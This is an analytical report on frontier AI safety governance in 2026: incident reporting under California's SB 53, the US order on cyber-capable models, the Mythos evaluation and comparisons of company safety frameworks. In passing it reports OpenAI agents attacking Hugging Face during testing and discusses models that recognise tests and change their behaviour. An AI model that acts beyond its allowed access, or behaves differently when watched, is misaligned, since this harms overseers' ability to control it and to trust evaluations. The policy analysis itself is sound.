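California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from developers and the public through a confidential portal. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* credits the major developers with establishing frameworks as an industry best practice. It explains that the state made reporting mandatory because not all developers report consistently or sufficiently.

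The state can share what it learns but does not have to. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, allows the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A report could therefore help state officials but never reach the federal officials who know most about the threat.

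There is not yet a public record from which to judge how well this works. The office's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no filing so far. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports companies have submitted. The annual report will be anonymised, so readers may learn that an incident happened but not whose model was involved.

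The main argument for these duties is that lawmakers face an evidence dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains that acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence and giving public bodies some power to check it. One of the report's writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group is at OpenAI. All three organizations have a stake in the law.

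In Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice give their frameworks and reports on their models to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models. The AI Act also lets the Commission request information, and it sent requests in August 2026. With a request, unlike a voluntary report, an official chooses the question, so a company asked how often an agent left its test environment can't answer by describing its biology filters. But outsiders will probably not see most of the answers, so it is hard to tell whether the AI Office is learning much that companies had kept from it.

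Legislation created these duties, so what officials learn from them is an effect of the laws. Frameworks contributed only to the extent that they helped bring about those laws.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States government chose a voluntary arrangement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

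Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they can work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as utilities and banks, to use a powerful model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. The order explicitly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

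Like a company framework, the arrangement has a capability threshold and an action that follows. But the government sets the threshold, so officials do not have to rely on each company's view of what is dangerous. The arrangement is also much narrower than most frameworks, since the benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A company whose model could help somebody make a biological weapon would have no reason under this order to ask whether the model was covered.

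According to Fortune (2026), the administration presented the finished arrangement to companies in early August, and those at the White House meeting agreed to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text.

Most of what is known about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and does not clearly define state-of-the-art ability or national security risk. During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

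Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because results from an early version may not apply to the one people will use, but it also means the government learns about the model late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a review just before launch would not have warned officials about that. California's summaries of risk from internal use are better suited to this problem, although they go to a state office that has no classified benchmark.

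A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that companies may feel they have little choice about taking part, because refusing could invite national security scrutiny and damage their reputations. If so, the government gets more information than it would from a truly optional scheme, and the companies' decision to take part is weak evidence of how far their own frameworks influence them.

### From a test of Claude Mythos Preview to government action

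In April 2026 the UK institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. The evaluation gave officials an account of the model from someone other than its developer. This was more valuable than usual because ordinary researchers could not use the model to check Anthropic's claims.

The American government reacted within weeks. By early May, as Tom's Hardware noted, there were reports that Mythos had prompted the Trump administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. The order that followed in June had no mandatory review, and its 30-day window replaced an earlier proposal for 90 days. But it gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also told the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural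 hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

In this case nearly every step of the information route is visible. A company found a dangerous ability and disclosed it, outside experts examined the model, and a government took measures that could lower the risk. Whether they did depends on how many flaws people fixed before attackers found them.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic's framework contributed. Earlier cyber testing under the framework may have helped the company recognise what the model could do. But the UK institute's access did not depend on the framework, and Anthropic's decision to withhold the model would have made news anyway. Officials in Washington may have relied more on Anthropic's announcement, or on their own briefings, than on the British evaluation. The framework probably helped produce the evidence, but the sequence of events is not enough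 to show that it led to the order.

Officials may not act on test results even when they have them, as the American government's later treatment of Anthropic's models shows. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI's director received a briefing on their technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. Yet Transformer reports that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

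Here a government with good information took a drastic step, but the information was apparently not the deciding factor. A count of government actions that followed an evaluation would include the export controls as a success for the information route, probably wrongly.

Britain's AISI seems to get more use out of its findings than CAISI does. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. AISI cannot compel companies to fix them, but it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Its findings can therefore reach both the company that can fix the model and the officials who have to prepare for an attack. Transformer, which made this comparison, is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that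 two of the Carnegie report's writers have joined. Its article argues for a stronger CAISI, though the comparison rests largely on public documents.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI learned in August 2026 of a breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. Unless officials had discovered the breach themselves, they could not use that time to investigate it or protect the portal.

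OpenAI had published a framework more than two years earlier, but this did not lead to a prompt warning. Frameworks mostly cover planned tests and the safeguards that follow from them. The Mythos evaluation fitted that pattern, since a government institute with experienced testers was ready to examine the model. The Medicare breach, by contrast, was unexpected and happened in another country, and the people who most needed the information ran a health service.

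The delay also fits OpenAI's description of its earlier disclosures as ad hoc. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observes that companies found virtually all of the year's incidents after the fact. A warning system that depends on the developer therefore has two delays, one before the company notices the problem and another while it decides whom to tell.

SB 53 might not have done much better in this case. If nobody was hurt and the breach involved neither stolen weights nor a model deceiving its developer, it would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident. If it had counted, the report would have gone to California. The statute lists the federal government among the bodies with which the state may share the report, but no foreign government. Australia would have needed its own reporting rule, or a clear promise from OpenAI to tell any affected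 government within a set number of days. A voluntary framework could easily include such a promise, which would burden a developer far less than pausing development.

### Did the information produce agreement about risk?

Anthropic had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but in February 2026 it said that the thresholds had produced little consensus for action. Karnofsky reported some success that month towards what looks like the same goal.

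Karnofsky and Anthropic are partly talking about different things. Karnofsky points out that as models did better on tests of dangerous abilities, developers acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards. He also thinks Anthropic's published risk assessments have been useful inside and outside the company. All this can be true even if governments still disagree about how large the risk is and what to do about it. Anthropic's hope was harder to fulfil because it required the evidence to persuade people who did not already share its concerns.

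The invented biology test from the previous section shows why weak evidence can have both effects. Dangerous models pass it 99 percent of the time and harmless ones 60 percent. Suppose one official initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5 percent, and another puts it at 50 percent. When the model passes, the sceptic's estimate should rise to about 8 percent and the worried official's to about 62 percent. Both now take the risk more seriously, which is the kind of success Karnofsky reports. But they still disagree about whether the model is probably safe, and the gap between their estimates has grown from 45 percentage points to 54.

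A better test would bring the sceptic and the worried official closer to agreement. If harmless models passed only 2 percent of the time, the same result would make the sceptic about 72 percent sure that the model was dangerous and the official 98 percent sure. In biology, testers have not had evidence of that quality.

Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that models would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade the world. On its original page, METR considered that a company might have to continue development it thought unsafe because rivals were rushing ahead. The company would then say publicly that its models posed an immediate catastrophic risk. Karnofsky says this language reflected an overestimate of how much the tests would reveal and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven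 safe.

Agreement is closer on cyber risk, because a model that breaks into a real computer system leaves little doubt about what it can do. The Carnegie report describes how models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The American order covered cyber abilities but none of the other dangers in the companies' frameworks. That suggests officials respond more readily to a demonstration than to a company's statement that it can no longer rule out a danger.

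Even officials who accepted that models posed a cyber risk disagreed about whether to require a review before release and how long it should last. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that the people involved care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry. Two officials with identical estimates of the danger could reach opposite decisions if one worried more about falling behind China.

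Anthropic's more pessimistic account fits the evidence on governments better. Karnofsky's account fits what happened among people who already worked on AI risk, but it is weaker evidence because he helped design the project he describes. Some of the agreement came from accidents, which would have alarmed people even if no company had set thresholds beforehand.

### Selective disclosure, weak agencies and false comfort

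A developer can comply with its framework and still tell officials very little. It chooses the tests, decides which results to explain, and can publish a confident summary of an uncertain finding. SB 53 only partly solves this problem. The California committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' public disclosures, which only have to explain whether and how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks.

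Defenders of the reports can answer that even an incomplete report is easier to challenge than silence. If one company describes its tests in detail and a rival publishes two vague pages, officials can ask the rival why. Karnofsky expects such comparisons to put pressure on companies, though he says how much will depend on how worried people are about AI. Government access to models is a stronger answer, because testers can discover things the company left out or never noticed. But testers still need to be given the right model, enough time and, where necessary, reduced safeguards.

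The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 could provide another check. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Sanger adds that they committed to place outside experts inside the development process who can raise the alarm. The auditors and experts should see more than readers of a published report do. But if an auditor reports only to the company that hired it, officials may learn no more than before.

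Another objection is that governments cannot use the information they already have. Transformer reports that CAISI, the American center, has about $15 million this year, while AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April, and his successor resigned in July after three months. Long reports from a dozen companies would burden a small office even if its leadership were stable.

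More money would help CAISI, and some in Congress have tried to provide it. One bill would raise its funding to $20 million and give it a firmer legal basis, and another, still in draft, would authorise $100 million. But Transformer describes the center's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, and says the center is weak because nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to it. More staff would produce better findings, but powerful officials could still ignore them. Frameworks can do little about this. At best they train people whom an agency may later hire, and make companies' test results easier for a small staff to understand.

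In June 2026 the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the National Cyber Director was among the officials who gave the instruction, and that the center was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, and Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the restriction. The ban cannot have been complete, because Khanna's letter cites an assessment of Kimi K3 that the center and its British counterpart published in July.

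A government has reason to keep some test results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. It can also act on findings without publishing them. But secret results cannot persuade Congress or foreign governments, teach smaller developers anything, or add to the common knowledge about risk that Karnofsky and METR hoped to create. When the government's own testers stop releasing results, published frameworks and risk reports become more valuable but also harder to check.

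Reassuring reports could even make things worse, because an official who reads that a company tests carefully and considers the risk low may decide that a rule can wait. Waiting does little harm if the company is right, but if it has missed something, its report has delayed the response when it was most needed. The sixteen companies that promised frameworks in Seoul gave governments a reason to think that somebody was dealing with the problem. President Trump offered a similar reassurance about the 2026 accord when he said the companies would be "policing each other".

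Reassurance may not always have this effect. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the voluntary pledge that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, told Sanger that its drafters knew it would not be enough and that Biden followed it with an executive order. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic and other firms. The pledge evidently did not stop the government from going further, although Trump later overrode the order. A risk report can also alarm its readers, as when a company admits that it can no longer show that its model is safe. Much depends on whether companies report their doubts as clearly as their successes, and whether outsiders can tell when they don't.

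More disclosure will help less if models distort the evidence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that officials can overcome ordinary commercial secrecy by making a company open its files, but that this stops working when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. The company could then hand over every result and still unknowingly mislead the government. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, from those for criminal sentencing software to frontier developers' voluntary commitments. He rated them all himself, and he acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems may look worse only because they were badly designed. His argument about tests does not depend on those ratings. It gives officials a reason to ask for records of what models did in ordinary use as well as their test scores, which makes prompt incident reports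 more important.

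## Do frameworks raise the standard across the industry?

Two companies had a safety framework at the end of 2023, and twelve did by December 2025. Either a race to the top or a fashion for documents that take little effort to write would produce growth like that. Telling which it was requires knowing why companies adopted frameworks, how much they promised in them, and whether they promise more or less in later versions.

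### The order of adoption

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies promise frameworks at the Seoul summit |
| August 2024 | METR compares the frameworks of three companies |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft |
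| August 2025 | xAI publishes its final version |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.0 |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with frameworks |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 |

Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. That is fair for OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. It published its framework in the same month that governments brought companies together in Seoul to promise such frameworks.

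According to METR, four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Every company that published a framework had also signed the commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither.

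### Why frameworks spread

If companies imitated Anthropic because they competed with it, its closest rivals should have published their frameworks first, without waiting for a government to ask. OpenAI fits this well. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) write in their commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But the British government was already encouraging such policies in 2023, and METR was advising on them, so even OpenAI may have had other reasons.

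If government pressure led companies to write frameworks, there should have been a surge after May 2024 among the companies that signed at Seoul, and that is roughly what happened. METR's August 2024 comparison covered only three frameworks, so the other nine almost certainly came after the summit, and all nine were from signatories. Some of this is selection, because a company that already meant to write a framework had little reason not to promise one. The pressure was also weak, since eight of the twenty signatories had no framework in METR's count a year and a half after the summit.

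Shared advisers could spread frameworks to companies that hardly compete with Anthropic, with the timing depending on when the adviser arrived. The clearest example is G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, helped write G42's framework, which is more detailed than those of several much larger firms. METR came up with the idea of such frameworks and promoted it, which probably explains some of the resemblance between the other companies' frameworks.

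A company might also publish a framework to attract staff. If so, companies that hire from the small pool of safety-minded researchers would be likely to adopt early and write frameworks those researchers respect. Anthropic and OpenAI fit this pattern, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI recruit from much the same pool and wrote weaker frameworks. Stelling and colleagues say that companies often respond to public ratings when hiring is at stake. Their scores do not depend on this claim, but their evidence for it is weak, because one of the four works they cite is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian students.

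If companies adopted frameworks because they expected a law, adoption should have risen as bills advanced, particularly among companies that sold in Europe or California. This cannot explain the frameworks adopted in 2023, but it may explain some of those adopted in 2025. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company that expects such a law has reason to publish a framework but keep it vague.

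OpenAI probably wrote its framework in imitation of Anthropic's, while most of the later companies wrote theirs because of the Seoul summit. But at most a handful of companies had written such a document before the summit, and governments might not have asked for one if nobody had. Anthropic and METR may therefore have influenced the later adopters mainly by giving governments an example. That would still be an indirect effect of the first framework, though not quite the race between companies that Anthropic described.

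### What companies promise

METR records whether a framework covers a subject at all. Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much each company commits itself to. They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings:

- **Identification:** how the company looks for risks, including ones nobody has listed yet.
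- **Analysis:** how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that.
- **Treatment:** which safeguards it will apply and how it will check that they work.
- **Governance:** who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

Researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A bare mention earned 10 percent, and commitments worded as "we may" earned less than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored the criteria under the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores.

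| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
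| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of all peers | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row is the most useful for judging the race. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined these into one imaginary company. It would have G42's risk committee, OpenAI's safety advisory group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. It would score 54 percent, three times the median, using only measures that at least one company already has.

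If companies were matching one another's best practices, the typical framework would be closer to that ceiling. The gap is widest in governance, where copying should be easiest because banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Yet seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. For risk analysis, the ceiling itself is only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody has worked out how to do it well, but the failure to copy practices that already exist is more worrying.

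The leading companies could also learn from others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. NVIDIA, for example, commits to regular safety drills. But a company far from the frontier may find such promises easy to make because it doesn't expect to have to keep them soon.

METR's counts are much more favorable than these scores. METR finds that nine frameworks mention the timing or frequency of tests, while Stelling and colleagues score seven of the twelve companies at 10 percent or less for committing to a regular schedule. METR finds accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but only Anthropic has a clearly defined executive in charge of risk, and no company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model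 is 6 percent.

These scores are for documents, so a careful company that says little scores lower than one that promises a great deal and does nothing. The method also cannot detect thresholds set too high to be useful. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, so Anthropic's 34 percent does not mean that it does a third of what it should. SaferAI helped with the framework of G42, which came third. This is a conflict of interest, but the researchers disclose it and publish the reasons for every score.

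Outsiders also have trouble telling which company is ahead because the raters disagree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Both ratings may be reasonable, but if a job applicant or journalist saw only one, the company they admired would depend on which one they saw.

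### What companies did after promising the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the conduct of all sixteen companies that made voluntary pledges to the Biden administration. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models with simulated attacks, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do.

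The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company that did the work but published nothing about it therefore scored zero. Two people scored every indicator separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and resolved their disagreements in discussion with colleagues.

The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple did worst with 13, though it had had only five months to meet them. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, against 41 for everyone else. The forum may raise its members' standards, or the companies that join may be larger and more interested in safety.

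Companies did well on commitments that required little work. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of the fourteen did not make models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with its testing institute.

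Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven got zero, and the average was 17 percent according to the paper's summary. The results section gives 22.9 percent, but that cannot be right, because none of the other five companies satisfied more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 21 percent. Some companies may have kept quiet about good security to avoid helping thieves, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft described some of theirs.

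Wang and colleagues did not test whether the pledges changed anything, and they have no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that refused to sign. The highest-scoring companies may have already been doing what they pledged, as the researchers suspect was true of the early signatories. They recommend that future pledges require each company to report what it did differently as a result.

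### How standards loosen

A company can weaken its framework at any time, and some have. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were working, which let the researchers compare versions. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards, but in the final version, in August, it said only that it might show outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final version a month later left them out.

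Google DeepMind's framework became less precise. One threshold had covered models that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 dropped the number and the dates. It also replaced the three named internal councils that would review decisions with an "appropriate governance function". The framework still had the broadest coverage of any, and was the only one to include all four kinds of danger that Stelling and colleagues looked for.

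Neither company gave a clear reason for these changes. They may have found the old wording unworkable, or strengthened their internal practice while saying less in public, but outsiders cannot tell. Two companies are too few to establish a trend, but a race to the top should not have produced these revisions. The first edition of OpenAI's framework also included a team dedicated to finding new categories of risk. OpenAI has since dropped this commitment, and no company now has a comparable one.

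Competitor clauses can also lower standards, because they let a developer reduce its safeguards, or measure its risk, by reference to what rivals do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model could stay below the threshold because a rival's model is equally dangerous.

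Anthropic had a competitor clause from the beginning and later widened it, according to Williams and Freund. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it applied if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

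There is a good argument for such clauses when the danger is misuse. If a terrorist can choose among five models and one of them will help, better filters on the other four do not stop him. A company that pays for a better filter then loses customers without protecting anyone. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

The argument is much weaker for accidents, because each company's risk adds to the total. Suppose five companies each run an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 4.9 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls only to about 3.9 percent, so each can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the others, and all five can continue without breaking their frameworks.

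Competitor clauses can also let one company's lapse lower the standard across the industry. If one company replaces a filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests with one that stops 90 percent, a rival can invoke its own clause and argue that doing the same would add little risk. Both companies then treat 90 percent as the baseline for the next model. The decline stops only if a company refuses to use the clause or a government sets a minimum.

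### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed language describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That language had implied that Anthropic would pause if it had to. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, but moved protection against theft by states from its own future obligations to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

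Williams and Freund point out that this reversed Anthropic's starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. In exchange, it promised the regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it will grade itself against.

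The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, and delay as long as that takes.
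- If a rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The last of these is a competitor clause that pushes standards up, and it applies to current models. The two promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to. If it went ahead with a risky model because rivals had similar ones, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the risk report explaining why.

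Both promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic revised in April and again in July. A narrower definition makes the promises apply later. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools. The company says the threshold has been hard to define and is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement.

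Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it as the right decision rather than a reluctant retreat. He argues that no frontier company was ever going to pause for long because of a voluntary policy, and that some companies close behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In his view, a pledge to pause therefore distorts a careful company's decisions, while a careless company ignores the pledge until it drops it. He thinks it was better to say so early. If Anthropic had waited and then invoked its competitor clause, he expects that nobody would have been alarmed and that other companies would have learned they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

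Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops alone leaves the most careless companies to set the pace. Promises of the form "we will if you will" are a sensible response to that problem. Karnofsky, however, does not think coordination is the main problem, because he believes some rivals would race whatever the others offered. If he is right, the conditional promises will rarely take effect.

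Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also expect that a report admitting such risks would provoke a much weaker reaction than a pause. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty to a commitment it would not have kept. They also value the risk reports, especially for covering models the company uses only internally.

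They would have liked firmer commitments, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. They mainly fear that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without copying its new reports. In their view, whether the change does good on balance depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

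The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He welcomes the candour and agrees that Anthropic should not pause merely because it once said it would. But he argues that people relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He thinks that Anthropic's acceptance that competition makes restraint impossible will make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety and encourage those who never wanted to make them.

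Anthropic's defenders can point to the policy's text, which always allowed for revision and contained the competitor clause. Zvi responds by citing what Anthropic's staff said about the policy. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear and that anyone who missed them had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and is responsible for that impression.

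On that evidence, Anthropic got credit for a firmer promise than it had written down. The reputational race depends on people believing such promises, so other companies may be hurt too. An employee or official who took the old policy at face value will probably trust the next company's framework less.

It is less clear that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework lowered anyone else's standards. xAI had loosened its framework six months earlier and Google DeepMind five months earlier, while Anthropic's implied commitment to pause was still in place. This suggests that the commitment did little to hold up standards across the industry. Version 3.0 could still speed up the decline that had already begun. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long published explanations of its changes with the silence of the other two companies.

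### Whether rivals have followed

Risk reports and roadmaps offer a new way to test whether one company's safety practices spread to others, because Anthropic introduced them on a known date and other companies can easily copy them. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. If another company starts to do so, it will be hard to credit Anthropic alone, because California and the European Union now require broadly similar information, although much of it goes to officials and not to the public. A roadmap from another company would be better evidence of imitation, since Anthropic says that its own is much more detailed than existing laws require.

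OpenAI set out to rewrite its framework in the summer of 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That accident gave it a stronger motive than a rival's policy could have. If the new version includes regular reports on internal models, Anthropic's example may have influenced what OpenAI changed, but it would not explain why OpenAI decided to make changes.

The pledges of September 2026 spread much faster than frameworks did. All six companies that signed the White House accord accepted embedded experts at once, whereas it took more than a year after Anthropic published its framework for as many companies to publish theirs. But the speed is weak evidence of imitation, because the government brought the companies together, as it had at Seoul, and the accord is voluntary. After Seoul, many of the signatories took a long time to publish anything, and some never did.

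Each company can decide for itself which models the experts may examine, whether they see them before internal use begins, and whom they may tell. The substance of these pledges will depend on those decisions. Anthropic already requires that the outside reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company, and it lets them publish criticism of it as long as they do not reveal confidential information. If the other five companies give their embedded experts the same freedom, they will improve on the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, none of which offered it.

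## Which parts of the new laws came from company frameworks?

While xAI and Google DeepMind were loosening their frameworks, legislators were making the same kind of document compulsory. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, also calls for a framework. The state laws cover most of the subjects that company frameworks already covered. Many companies had also said they would stop developing a dangerous model, but the state laws don't require this.

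### The texts side by side

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary texts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It reports that all nine expect a developer to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the risks of its models and take measures to reduce them. They differ in how much they let the company decide.

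| Subject | Early company frameworks | EU Code, safety chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final version | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Most companies set their own | Company sets its own risk tiers | Company describes its own | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Evaluations | Company chooses tests and timing | Required | Company describes its method and summarises results at release | Similar to California | Similar to California |
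| Safeguards | Company says what it will apply at each level | Must bring risk down to a level the company has justified as acceptable | Company describes its own | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Weight security | Usually included | Required | Company describes its practices | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Governance | Varies widely | Company assigns responsibility for risk | Company describes its practices | Similar to California | Similar to California |
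| Outside review | Few firm promises | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but company must describe its use | Optional, but company must disclose its use | Independent audit every year |
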